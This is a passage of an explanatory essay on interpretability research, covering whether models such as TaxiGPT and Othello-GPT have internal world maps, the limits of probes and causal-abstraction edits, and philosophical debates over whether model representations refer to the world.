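Giving TaxiGPT its correct position prevents only some of its failures, which suggests that losing track of its position is not the only cause. Beckmann's team added the direction for the true intersection to the model's activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so the intervention prevented about two thirds of the failures. With adversarial detours, the share of successful rides rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so it prevented about a quarter.

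This edit acted at only one layer and one strength, so a better one might repair more. But some detour failures are of a different kind. In a larger run of the test without the edit, TaxiGPT made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides and stopped at the wrong place on 10.7%.

Vafa and colleagues define a model as having recovered a world only if the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. TaxiGPT does not meet this definition, and their warning that it is fragile stands. But these results don't show that its internal map is incoherent, because a model with a good map can produce the same bad routes if it tracks its position poorly.

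TaxiGPT is also not a reliable navigator, despite its accurate map. Its current location can be read from the model, and the model uses that information, but not reliably enough to meet the third of the five claims. Beckmann's team also examined two smaller random-walk models, which completed about 78% of rides with adversarial detours, although their maps were no better than TaxiGPT's by most measures. They lost track of their location less often, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same data six times instead of once.

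### Models without much of a map

Vafa's verdict fits the two models trained on shortest paths much better. Beckmann's team applied the same measurements to all three.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the position edit works more than half the time | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
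| Next intersection decoded | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Both shortest-path models have usable information about direction, so they can head roughly the right way without a good representation of the streets. This is enough for ordinary trips, but it seems to be useless once a detour takes the taxi off the routes the models learned.

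The 12.7% understates how much information the first model contains about the taxi's location, because it is based on differences between average activations and a strict pass mark. In a separate experiment on this model, a trained probe identified the intersection 92.3% of the time, against 53.9% for the averages. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next turn as intended in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for edits based on the averages. The probe was therefore a worse guide to what the model uses, despite its higher accuracy, and a researcher who relied on it alone would have rated this model's map far too highly.

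### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Accurate predictions can also come from a mechanism quite unlike the one a scientist would use. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of these a transformer learns. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

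The researchers reasoned that how a model generalises from a few examples reveals its assumptions. They therefore trained the transformer a little further, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have predicted the force at the other points well, but its predictions were poor.

They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the transformer's predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

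Three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor predictions on a small version of the task, though all three could presumably state Newton's law if asked. Each was given the positions of a planet and ten values of an unnamed quantity, which was the force, and had to predict the remaining values. The masses are constant within a solar system, so the force depended only on distance. The test covered five solar systems and is not good evidence about later models.

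Vafa and colleagues ran a more general version of the test on Othello networks. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 examples, and checked whether it treated two move sequences alike when they led to the same board. The networks often did not, and they tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same next moves. The team concludes that the networks rely on a coarser grouping than the true board. TaxiGPT is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because it groups intersections by legal turns and still tells almost all of them apart.

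On the random-label test, the Othello transformer scored no better than an untrained one. In another of their tests, both had to learn which player had more discs, and the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy while the untrained one reached 75.4%. Pretraining had evidently taught the network something reusable about the board that the random-label test did not detect.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the orbit result. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals began with unrelated vectors, so the transformer had to learn which were close together. It learned this only roughly, as a linear readout of the coordinates from the token vectors had an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on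 them.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. A model that could look back over 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A model that saw only the last two positions did the reverse, encoding the force with an R² of about 0.999. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model predicted better, so the task gave no reason to prefer Newton's account.

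They relied on linear probes and made no edits, and the force may be readable for a less interesting reason. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is approximately

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

The short-context model receives the last two positions and predicts the next one. If its activations contain all three positions, a linear probe can approximately calculate the components of the force from them, whether or not the model used the force to make its prediction. This would not explain why the probe also recovers the size of the force, which is not a linear function of the positions. Still, it would be much better evidence that the model is Newtonian if editing the encoded force changed the predicted position as Newton's laws require.

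### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good definition is not a safe sign that a language model understands a concept, though people usually take it as one when a speaker gives it. According to the paper, exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. A model might get things wrong in ways that no person would, and so pass the exam without understanding the material. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages in the story about Potemkin.

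"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they often made errors when using them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme. The paper's "potemkin rate", based on the errors models made with concepts they had defined correctly, was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

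The models got about 28% of the examples wrong. The reported figure is 0.55 because recognising an example is a yes-or-no task, and the team doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticises the doubling as a way to inflate the numbers. The other two rates are not doubled, and 40% is a lot of errors for models that had just given correct definitions.

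Mancoridis and colleagues base the comparison with people on examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some examples are persuasive. But students also learn definitions they cannot apply, and without human scores on the same tasks, it is hard to know how unusual the models' failures are.

The researchers also attribute the failures partly to conflicting representations inside the models, because models sometimes rejected their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. But the researchers did not examine any activations, and the taxi case shows that a model with an accurate representation can still behave inconsistently. Their numbers also fit the explanation poorly. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but misapplied concepts about as often as the other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself in about 30%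 of cases but had the lowest error rates for producing and editing examples.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the gap between stating something and applying it has not disappeared. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model identified people's mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of questions correctly when it had to use those mental states to predict or judge behaviour. On OpenToM, the largest gap for any model was 8.5 points. Changing the prompts closed part of the gap, which suggests that at least some of it comes from how the models use what they represent.

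### The right ranking and the wrong threshold

Researchers who find information in a model's activations that is missing from its answers often say that the model knows more than it shows. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 1,200 sets of logical premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. This constant answer explains much of the gap between the information in its activations and the information in its answers.

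A linear probe on its activations did far better, with an AUC of 0.96 even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

They then looked at the scores the model gives to its two possible answers:

m = z(YES) − z(NO)

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin m is above zero. The margin was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, but it was usually higher for the valid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. Most of the information that the probe found was therefore already in the model's output scores, but the cutoff of zero was too low to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones.

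Villuri and colleagues replaced the cutoff of zero with a value τ that they fitted on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested on the remaining one. With τ at about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above the cutoff to almost exactly on it, and accuracy rose to about 82%.

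The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in this model and only about 0.01 in versions with four and eight billion parameters. Some of the probe's success also had little to do with logic. A probe on activations from the conclusion alone still scored 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions were less plausible. On a task about routes across a grid, where the researchers had removed such clues, the probe scored 0.58 on routes too long for the model to follow. The low score shows that the method does not find hidden knowledge everywhere.

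A threshold cannot explain every such gap. When the researchers asked for the letters "A" and "B" instead of words, some larger models ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which changing the threshold cannot correct. A threshold is also unlikely to explain much of the potemkin result. A bias towards "yes" could cause errors in recognising examples, but not in writing or editing them, and most of the models in that study were far larger than Qwen3-0.6B. Villuri and colleagues tested only models with up to eight billion parameters, on artificial tasks, and did not edit activations.

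It is still worth comparing a model's behaviour with its internal map before concluding from a wrong answer that the model lacks the information, or from a successful probe that it is hiding it. Qwen3-0.6B needed a different cutoff, TaxiGPT needed a stronger position signal, and the shortest-path models probably needed different training data. Their wrong answers alone would not have revealed this. But a correct internal representation of a disease is of little help to a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis if the model does not use that representation in her patient's case.

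## Mathematical limits on what probes and interventions can prove

Every experiment described so far relies on matching a network's activations to something else, such as a board, a street plan or the word "France". A researcher with enough freedom in choosing the match can find one in almost any object. Philosophers noticed this long before language models existed, and computer scientists have now proved a version of it for neural networks.

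The mathematician Max Newman raised the problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know nothing about the physical world except its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman replied that we would then know hardly anything about it, and Russell conceded the point. For example, we can give any four pebbles the structure of a family made up of a grandmother, her daughter and the daughter's two sons. We write one person's name on each pebble and define a relation R that holds between two pebbles whenever the names on them belong to a mother and her child. We could do this with any four objects, so if we learn only that a set of objects has this structure under some relation, we learn only that there are four of them. The claim becomes informative if someone specifies the relation in advance, for example "is heavier than".

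Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object goes through the states of every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. He meant this as an objection to functionalism, which he had helped found. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the running program.

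### A stone that tracks a taxi

A hypothetical machine tracks a taxi driving round a single block. It has four states, one for each corner, numbered clockwise. Command C moves the taxi one corner clockwise, and command A moves it one corner anticlockwise. The taxi starts at corner 1 and receives the commands C, C, C, A.

We can record the exact physical state of a stone warming in the sun at the start and after each command. These five states, s₀ to s₄, all differ because the stone keeps getting warmer.

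| | Start | C | C | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stone's state | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |

If "corner 3" means "s₂ or s₄" and each other label means one physical state, the stone was in the right state at every step. Putnam argues that the same kind of relabelling works for any object and any such machine.

The stone matches the machine only for the commands that were actually given. If the third command had been A, the machine would have gone back to corner 2, but the stone would still have warmed to s₃, which the labels equate with corner 4. The machine has eight rules, one for each combination of corner and command, and this run used only four of them. If an implementation has to follow all eight rules whatever the commands, the stone does not implement the machine, and neither does Searle's wall under labels that fit only a single run.

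But a stone does if someone scratches a C or an A into it for each command. Each sequence of commands then leaves a different pattern, and an observer can label each pattern with the corner the taxi would have reached. For example, CC and AA mean corner 3, and CA and AC mean corner 1. These labels are correct for every possible sequence, although the observer has done all the tracking. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of their robot instructions to guard against the same problem.

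The philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed such cases in 1996, proposed a stricter requirement. The machine's state must divide into parts, each part must match a separate part of the object, and the parts of the object must affect one another as the parts of the machine do.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm, and it develops Chalmers's idea with the mathematics of cause and effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. Given two pairs of pictures, the subject has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. One algorithm for this has three steps:

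- B₁: do the first two pictures match?
- B₂: do the last two pictures match?
- C: do B₁ and B₂ have the same answer?

In a simple network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are numbers that represent the first two pictures. Both neurons are zero if the pictures match, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so the two neurons together correspond to B₁.

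A researcher tests such a match with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. She then copies the activations that supposedly correspond to B₂ from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. She makes the same swap in the algorithm to find out what the answer should be.

| | First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
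| Base | Circle, square | Star, star | Differ | Match | No |
| Source | Circle, circle | Star, moon | Match | Differ | No |
| Base with the source's B₂ | Circle, square | Star, star | Differ | Differ | Yes |

The answer to both inputs is "no", so a network that answers "yes" after the swap cannot merely have copied the source's answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In its general form, the condition is

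τ(network run with edit i) = algorithm run with edit ω(i)

where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for edits.

A trained network usually spreads the information about B₂ over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore convert the activations h into new coordinates with an invertible function φ, the alignment map. They swap the coordinates assigned to B₂ and convert back with φ⁻¹. In a network trained on the picture task, Geiger and others failed to match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but rotating the activations, which is a linear map, was enough to produce a match. *Distributed alignment search*, the standard way to find this rotation, trains the rotation until the swaps produce the predicted answers.

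### Any network, any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
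2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in their proper order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

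The proof works like the scratched stone example. Because no two inputs produce the same activations, φ can be chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. The coordinate assigned to B₂ then determines the source input, and therefore the answer to B₂. A swap combines coordinates from two different inputs. If no single input could produce that combination, φ⁻¹ can map it to any activations that no input produces, without affecting how the network processes ordinary inputs. The proof chooses activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer, which exist by the third assumption. In effect, φ contains a lookup table with the right answer for every swap.

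The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter's team therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from linear ones to invertible neural networks. On small networks that had learned the picture task, linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

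They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two people is the giver and names the other. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A random model cannot do the task, which violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not predict this result. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

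When the sentences used to train the map had no names in common with those used to test it, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the random model. It was still perfect on the trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well.

### Is the limit on the map principled?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They also accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever any map at all connects the two, because the map would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. They argue that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child solves the picture task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to solve it with arrows too. A table of answers for shapes and faces would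 not support that prediction.

This limit is better motivated than linearity because it excludes tables of answers in any form. It also fits the experiment with unfamiliar names. However, its effectiveness depends on how new the test cases are. The maps for random models had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a researcher who tested only those sentences would have been misled. Geiger and colleagues also point out that Sutter's team found the maps difficult to learn. That was true of one algorithm for the picture task, whose score stayed near 50%, but not of the algorithm for the names, so the difficulty of finding a map is a poor safeguard.

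There is some reason to prefer linear maps too. The parts of a transformer that read from the residual stream begin, after a rescaling, by taking weighted sums of its numbers, so they can easily use information in linear form. Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They trained networks on a task that two algorithms solve equally well:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

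The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate results. In networks trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps scored almost perfectly for that algorithm and about 75% for the second. In networks trained to use the second, they scored almost perfectly for the second and about 65% for the first. Nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly for both algorithms in both sets of networks, so their scores did not show which algorithm a network used. The test favours linear maps, though, because training had put each intermediate result in its own block of neurons.

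Researchers still assume linearity partly for convenience. They have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a nonlinear form. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search mostly with linear maps would tend to miss one. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but acknowledge that they cannot formally justify it. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that these maps had learned some of the task as well.

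### Edits that open an unused path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that even an edit along a single direction can mislead. Suppose a layer consists of two numbers, (d, m). The first, d, differs between inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second, m, is 0 for every input in the experiment, but changing it would change the output. Input A produces the activations (4, 0) and input B produces (0, 0). Copying all of A's activations into the run on B leaves m at 0, so the output stays the same.

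Now suppose a researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The edited activations are

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v = (2, 2)

This raises m to 2 and changes the output, although m never varies when the network runs normally. The diagonal direction distinguishes A from B because of d, and it affects the output because of m. A researcher searching for directions with large effects could easily find it and would wrongly conclude that the network uses this layer to tell A from B.

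Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in the task of naming the person who receives something. Earlier work had shown that one multi-layer perceptron contributes almost nothing to this task, yet distributed alignment search found a direction in it that seemed to encode the positions of the names. Editing along this direction scored 46.7% on their measure of how far an edit shifts the model's choice between the names, while copying the layer's whole state scored −8%. They also found a direction in the residual stream that closer study of the mechanism supported, and they argue that edits there are less prone to the illusion. Most of the edits to Othello-GPT, TaxiGPT and Claude were in the residual stream.

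Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's team argued that the illusion may be an artefact of how Makelov's team evaluated the edits, and that it depends on how one defines causation. The argument has some merit, because one could say that the layer in the example contains two active signals, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose effects cancel out. Makelov and colleagues mention this reading but think it implausible, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in nearly every perceptron layer between two components that communicate a feature. Under either description, the layer's state as a whole makes no difference to the output in normal operation, so the choice between them hardly matters for the claim that a model uses some information.

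Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, put this into a general form. They prove that if one divides a state into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

effect of one part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole state

In the example, the diagonal direction raises m by 2, the direction perpendicular to it lowers m by 2, and the whole state has no effect. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

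This happens often in published work. On one benchmark, directions from distributed alignment search typically score two to three times as high as copying the whole state. One learned direction, located just before the output of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, shifted the model's judgment of film reviews about three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned edit with a copy of the whole state, which involves no training.

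### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It lists methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction, that have produced plausible findings in random networks.

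Its remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which does as well as the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this with probes on BERT and 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. The paper also repeats one of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on the coordinates of places, using the small model Pythia-160M. Probes on the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the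 difference was statistically clear by the last layer. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what the token vectors contain. But random layers lose some of the information that probes can read, so beating them is easier than improving on the token vectors.

Comparison with random networks does not help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. The paper gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Removing either component alone never changes the output, because the other is enough, so ablations would make each look unnecessary. Setting either one to 1 when X is 0 does change the output, so substituting a different value can detect a dependence that removal misses. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which edits will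 expose all the redundant routes, such as Claude's two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin".

### What makes a positive result informative

An edit is good evidence that a network uses some information if the right answer must have come from the network rather than the researcher's map. One way to ensure this is to fix the map before seeing the effects of any edits. Nanda and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT by fitting a direction to each square's contents, not to the moves that followed an edit, so the directions could not have stored the correct moves for each edited board. Sutter's maps succeeded on random networks because they were fitted to the results of the swaps. Adding a fixed direction to a random Othello network would presumably achieve little, since its later layers contain no rule for legal moves.

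Beckmann and colleagues were nearly as strict in their edits to TaxiGPT. They used the results only to choose a layer and a strength, and those two settings could not encode the correct turn for each of 200 scenes.

The swaps in Claude need more careful interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the word directions from prompts unrelated to the test questions, so the directions are unlikely to have contained the answers, but their method does favour directions with large effects. The extra successes they got by doubling the strength of the swaps are also weaker evidence about what the model does normally. It would be useful to compare the effect of the swaps with that of copying the whole state from a prompt about China into the same prompt about France.

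When a researcher trains the map on the effects of edits, the test cases have to differ from the training cases in whatever the map could have memorised, as the unfamiliar names did. The procedure should also fail on random networks. Passing both tests would still not show which algorithm the network uses. The Othello edits, for example, would give much the same result whether the network worked out the board with one general rule or with hundreds of local ones.

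## Whether an internal structure is about anything in the world

An edit can show that a model uses an internal map without showing what the map represents. TaxiGPT's internal states match the street plan of Manhattan, but the model has received only strings of tokens, so its map might be only a summary of which strings are allowed. The same doubt applies to a model whose vectors for colour words partly mirror the colours, since it may have learned only how people use the words.

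The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this doubt in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering A itself, much as B would have. When A mentions coconuts, she is referring to the fruit, but the octopus has no way of connecting the signal to the fruit, so its own messages about coconuts seem not to be about anything. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text can learn the form of language but not its meaning.

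They also expected the octopus to fail if A asked it something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version of the story A may never notice the switch. The argument works with this change too, because one can still ask whether flawless messages about coconuts refer to coconuts.

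Coelho Mollo and Millière call the connection between a representation and the thing it refers to *referential grounding*, and they distinguish it from several other things that people call grounding. For instance, linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog only connects two internal items, and the picture then needs its own connection to dogs. For this reason they deny that a camera or a robot body would by itself be enough to ground a model's representations. The octopus story doesn't settle whether those representations refer to anything either, because it relies on an intuition that is strongest for someone who already thinks that only direct contact with coconuts could make a signal be about them.

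### Place cells in rats

Some philosophers think a structure can represent things partly by mirroring them, as a map does. Their best-known example is the place cells in the hippocampus, a region of the brain. Each place cell is most active when a rat is in one particular place. Cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections among the cells mirrors the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the brain can also run this network "offline" and use the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. In these models, how well the rat finds its way depends on how closely the connections match its surroundings.

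In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether a language model could represent the world in the same way as the rat's brain. Correspondence alone is too easy to find to establish representation, as Newman's objection to Russell showed, but the rat's brain also exploits the correspondence. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams sets two conditions for exploitation.

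*Causal sensitivity* requires the system's processing to respond to the relations among its internal states. Shea imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour and that their shades happen to mirror some relation among things in the person's environment. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. *Success relevance* requires the system to do better at its task the more closely those internal relations match the relations among things outside it. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may respond to those internal distances, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help it catch flies.

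### A match with text instead of the world

The internal states of language models match calendars and maps too systematically for chance to be the main worry. Williams worries more that the match is a by-product. Colours that look alike may also have names that people use in similar ways. If so, a model whose states match the usage will also match the colours, even if only the match with usage helps it predict text.

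Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such a match can arise. Other researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. Karkada's team start from how often words occur near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. For the months, they find that to a good approximation

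P_ij = P_i P_j g(d_ij)

where d_ij is the number of months between the two, and g gets smaller as the gap grows. January and March, for example, appear together about as much as June and August do, once one allows for how common each word is.

Simple algorithms such as word2vec compute a vector for each word from frequencies like these, and Karkada and colleagues prove what the vectors must look like if the formula holds. Because only the gap matters, the main patterns in the table of frequencies are waves over the year. In the two most important directions, month number m has the coordinates

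r cos(2πm/12), r sin(2πm/12)

which put the twelve months at equal intervals around a circle of radius r. Years in history don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve made of slower and faster waves. A linear probe can add up a few of these waves to approximate a straight line, which is why it can recover dates. The team found much the same shapes inside large language models.

The circle remained even when they deleted every entry that paired one month with another from the table. Words such as "ski" still occur more often with "December" than with "August", and enough words are seasonal to recover the order of the months.

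Barenholtz looked for similar patterns in place names. The word vectors for eastern places tend to resemble those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western places are closer to those for words connected with American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these similarities would help a probe estimate a place's longitude, even though none of the words refers to a longitude.

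A model could therefore mirror the calendar or the globe using only word frequencies. People write about skiing in December because that is when there is snow, and the model learns from what they write, so the match is not an accident. Theories of content differ on whether this chain is enough to make the model's internal structure about the world. Karkada and colleagues remark that models with an internal colour wheel evidently have "a form of perceptual grounding". By Williams's standard this claim is premature, because the wheel might help the model only by matching the way people use colour words.

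Co-occurrence may not explain everything that models learn. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines models trained on speech to children, with separate tokens for the surroundings and for the words spoken. Early in training, co-occurrence counts accounted for much of the models' progress in linking the two kinds of token, but later progress in transformers diverged from the counts. Still, patterns in tokens can be much richer than counts of which ones appear together, so this result does not show that the models learned more than patterns in tokens.

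### Applying the two conditions

Abdou and colleagues' colour study establishes neither of Williams's conditions. They did not edit the arrangement of colour words inside the models, so their results don't establish whether the models' processing responds to it. They did not test whether a closer match with human colour vision would improve the models' predictions. On one of their measures, counts of nearby words did almost as well as the models, as one would expect if the match were a by-product.

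Editing experiments come closer. Williams discusses work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on how models answer questions about capital cities. To get from "Poland" to "Warsaw", certain layers add a vector to the activations. When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that the model's processing responds to a relation between its internal states, here the offset between its representations of a country and its capital.

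The design of transformers makes such sensitivity possible. Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs* that attention heads compare vectors directly by computing dot products between them, while older recurrent networks have no such operation. Researchers still have to test each relation separately, because a model that responds to one offset may ignore others.

Success relevance is harder to test because it requires first deciding what the model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write. He thinks the model's history determines which of these counts as success. Similarly, a frog snaps at any small black flying thing, but its task is to catch flies because flies fed its ancestors. Pre-training, the first and longest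 stage of a language model's training, rewards only probable text. Later training on human ratings also rewards true answers, so success can depend on the facts for a model trained this way.

A model with only pre-training could still use a map of the world to predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capitals and then depart from them. Williams proposes a test. Researchers would make one edit to bring the relations among the model's states closer to those in the real world, and another to bring them closer to the associations in text, then see which edit helped more. This requires the real-world relations and the textual associations to differ somewhere, and they probably do. For example, "Australia" is likely to occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

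Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran roughly half of this experiment on two pre-trained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used probes for latitude and longitude to shift a city's activations towards or away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country after shifts away from the true coordinates and slightly better after shifts towards them. This is good evidence of causal sensitivity, but Williams gives two reasons why it does not establish success relevance. Chen's team scored the models on true answers, although probable answers are the right standard for models trained only to predict text. They also did not try the competing edit towards patterns in text.

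Even the full test could rule out only the textual patterns that researchers thought to compare. Most written text probably continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", so a pattern that covers whole sentences fits the facts much better than a count of nearby words. In the version published in *Mind & Language*, Williams says explicitly that a case for real-world content requires "carefully eliminating" more deflationary alternatives.

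It may be impossible to tell whether a structure inside TaxiGPT represents the streets or only the rules for legal sequences of turns. A program generated the model's training rides from the street plan, so a complete set of those rules would also describe the streets. An edit that improved the structure's match with one would improve its match with the other.

### Content from a history of selection

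Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on a structure's history, which can sometimes distinguish structures that no edit can. Vafa's team built TaxiGPT's street plan from records of rides in Manhattan, so the model's states are causally linked to Manhattan but not to another town with the same plan.

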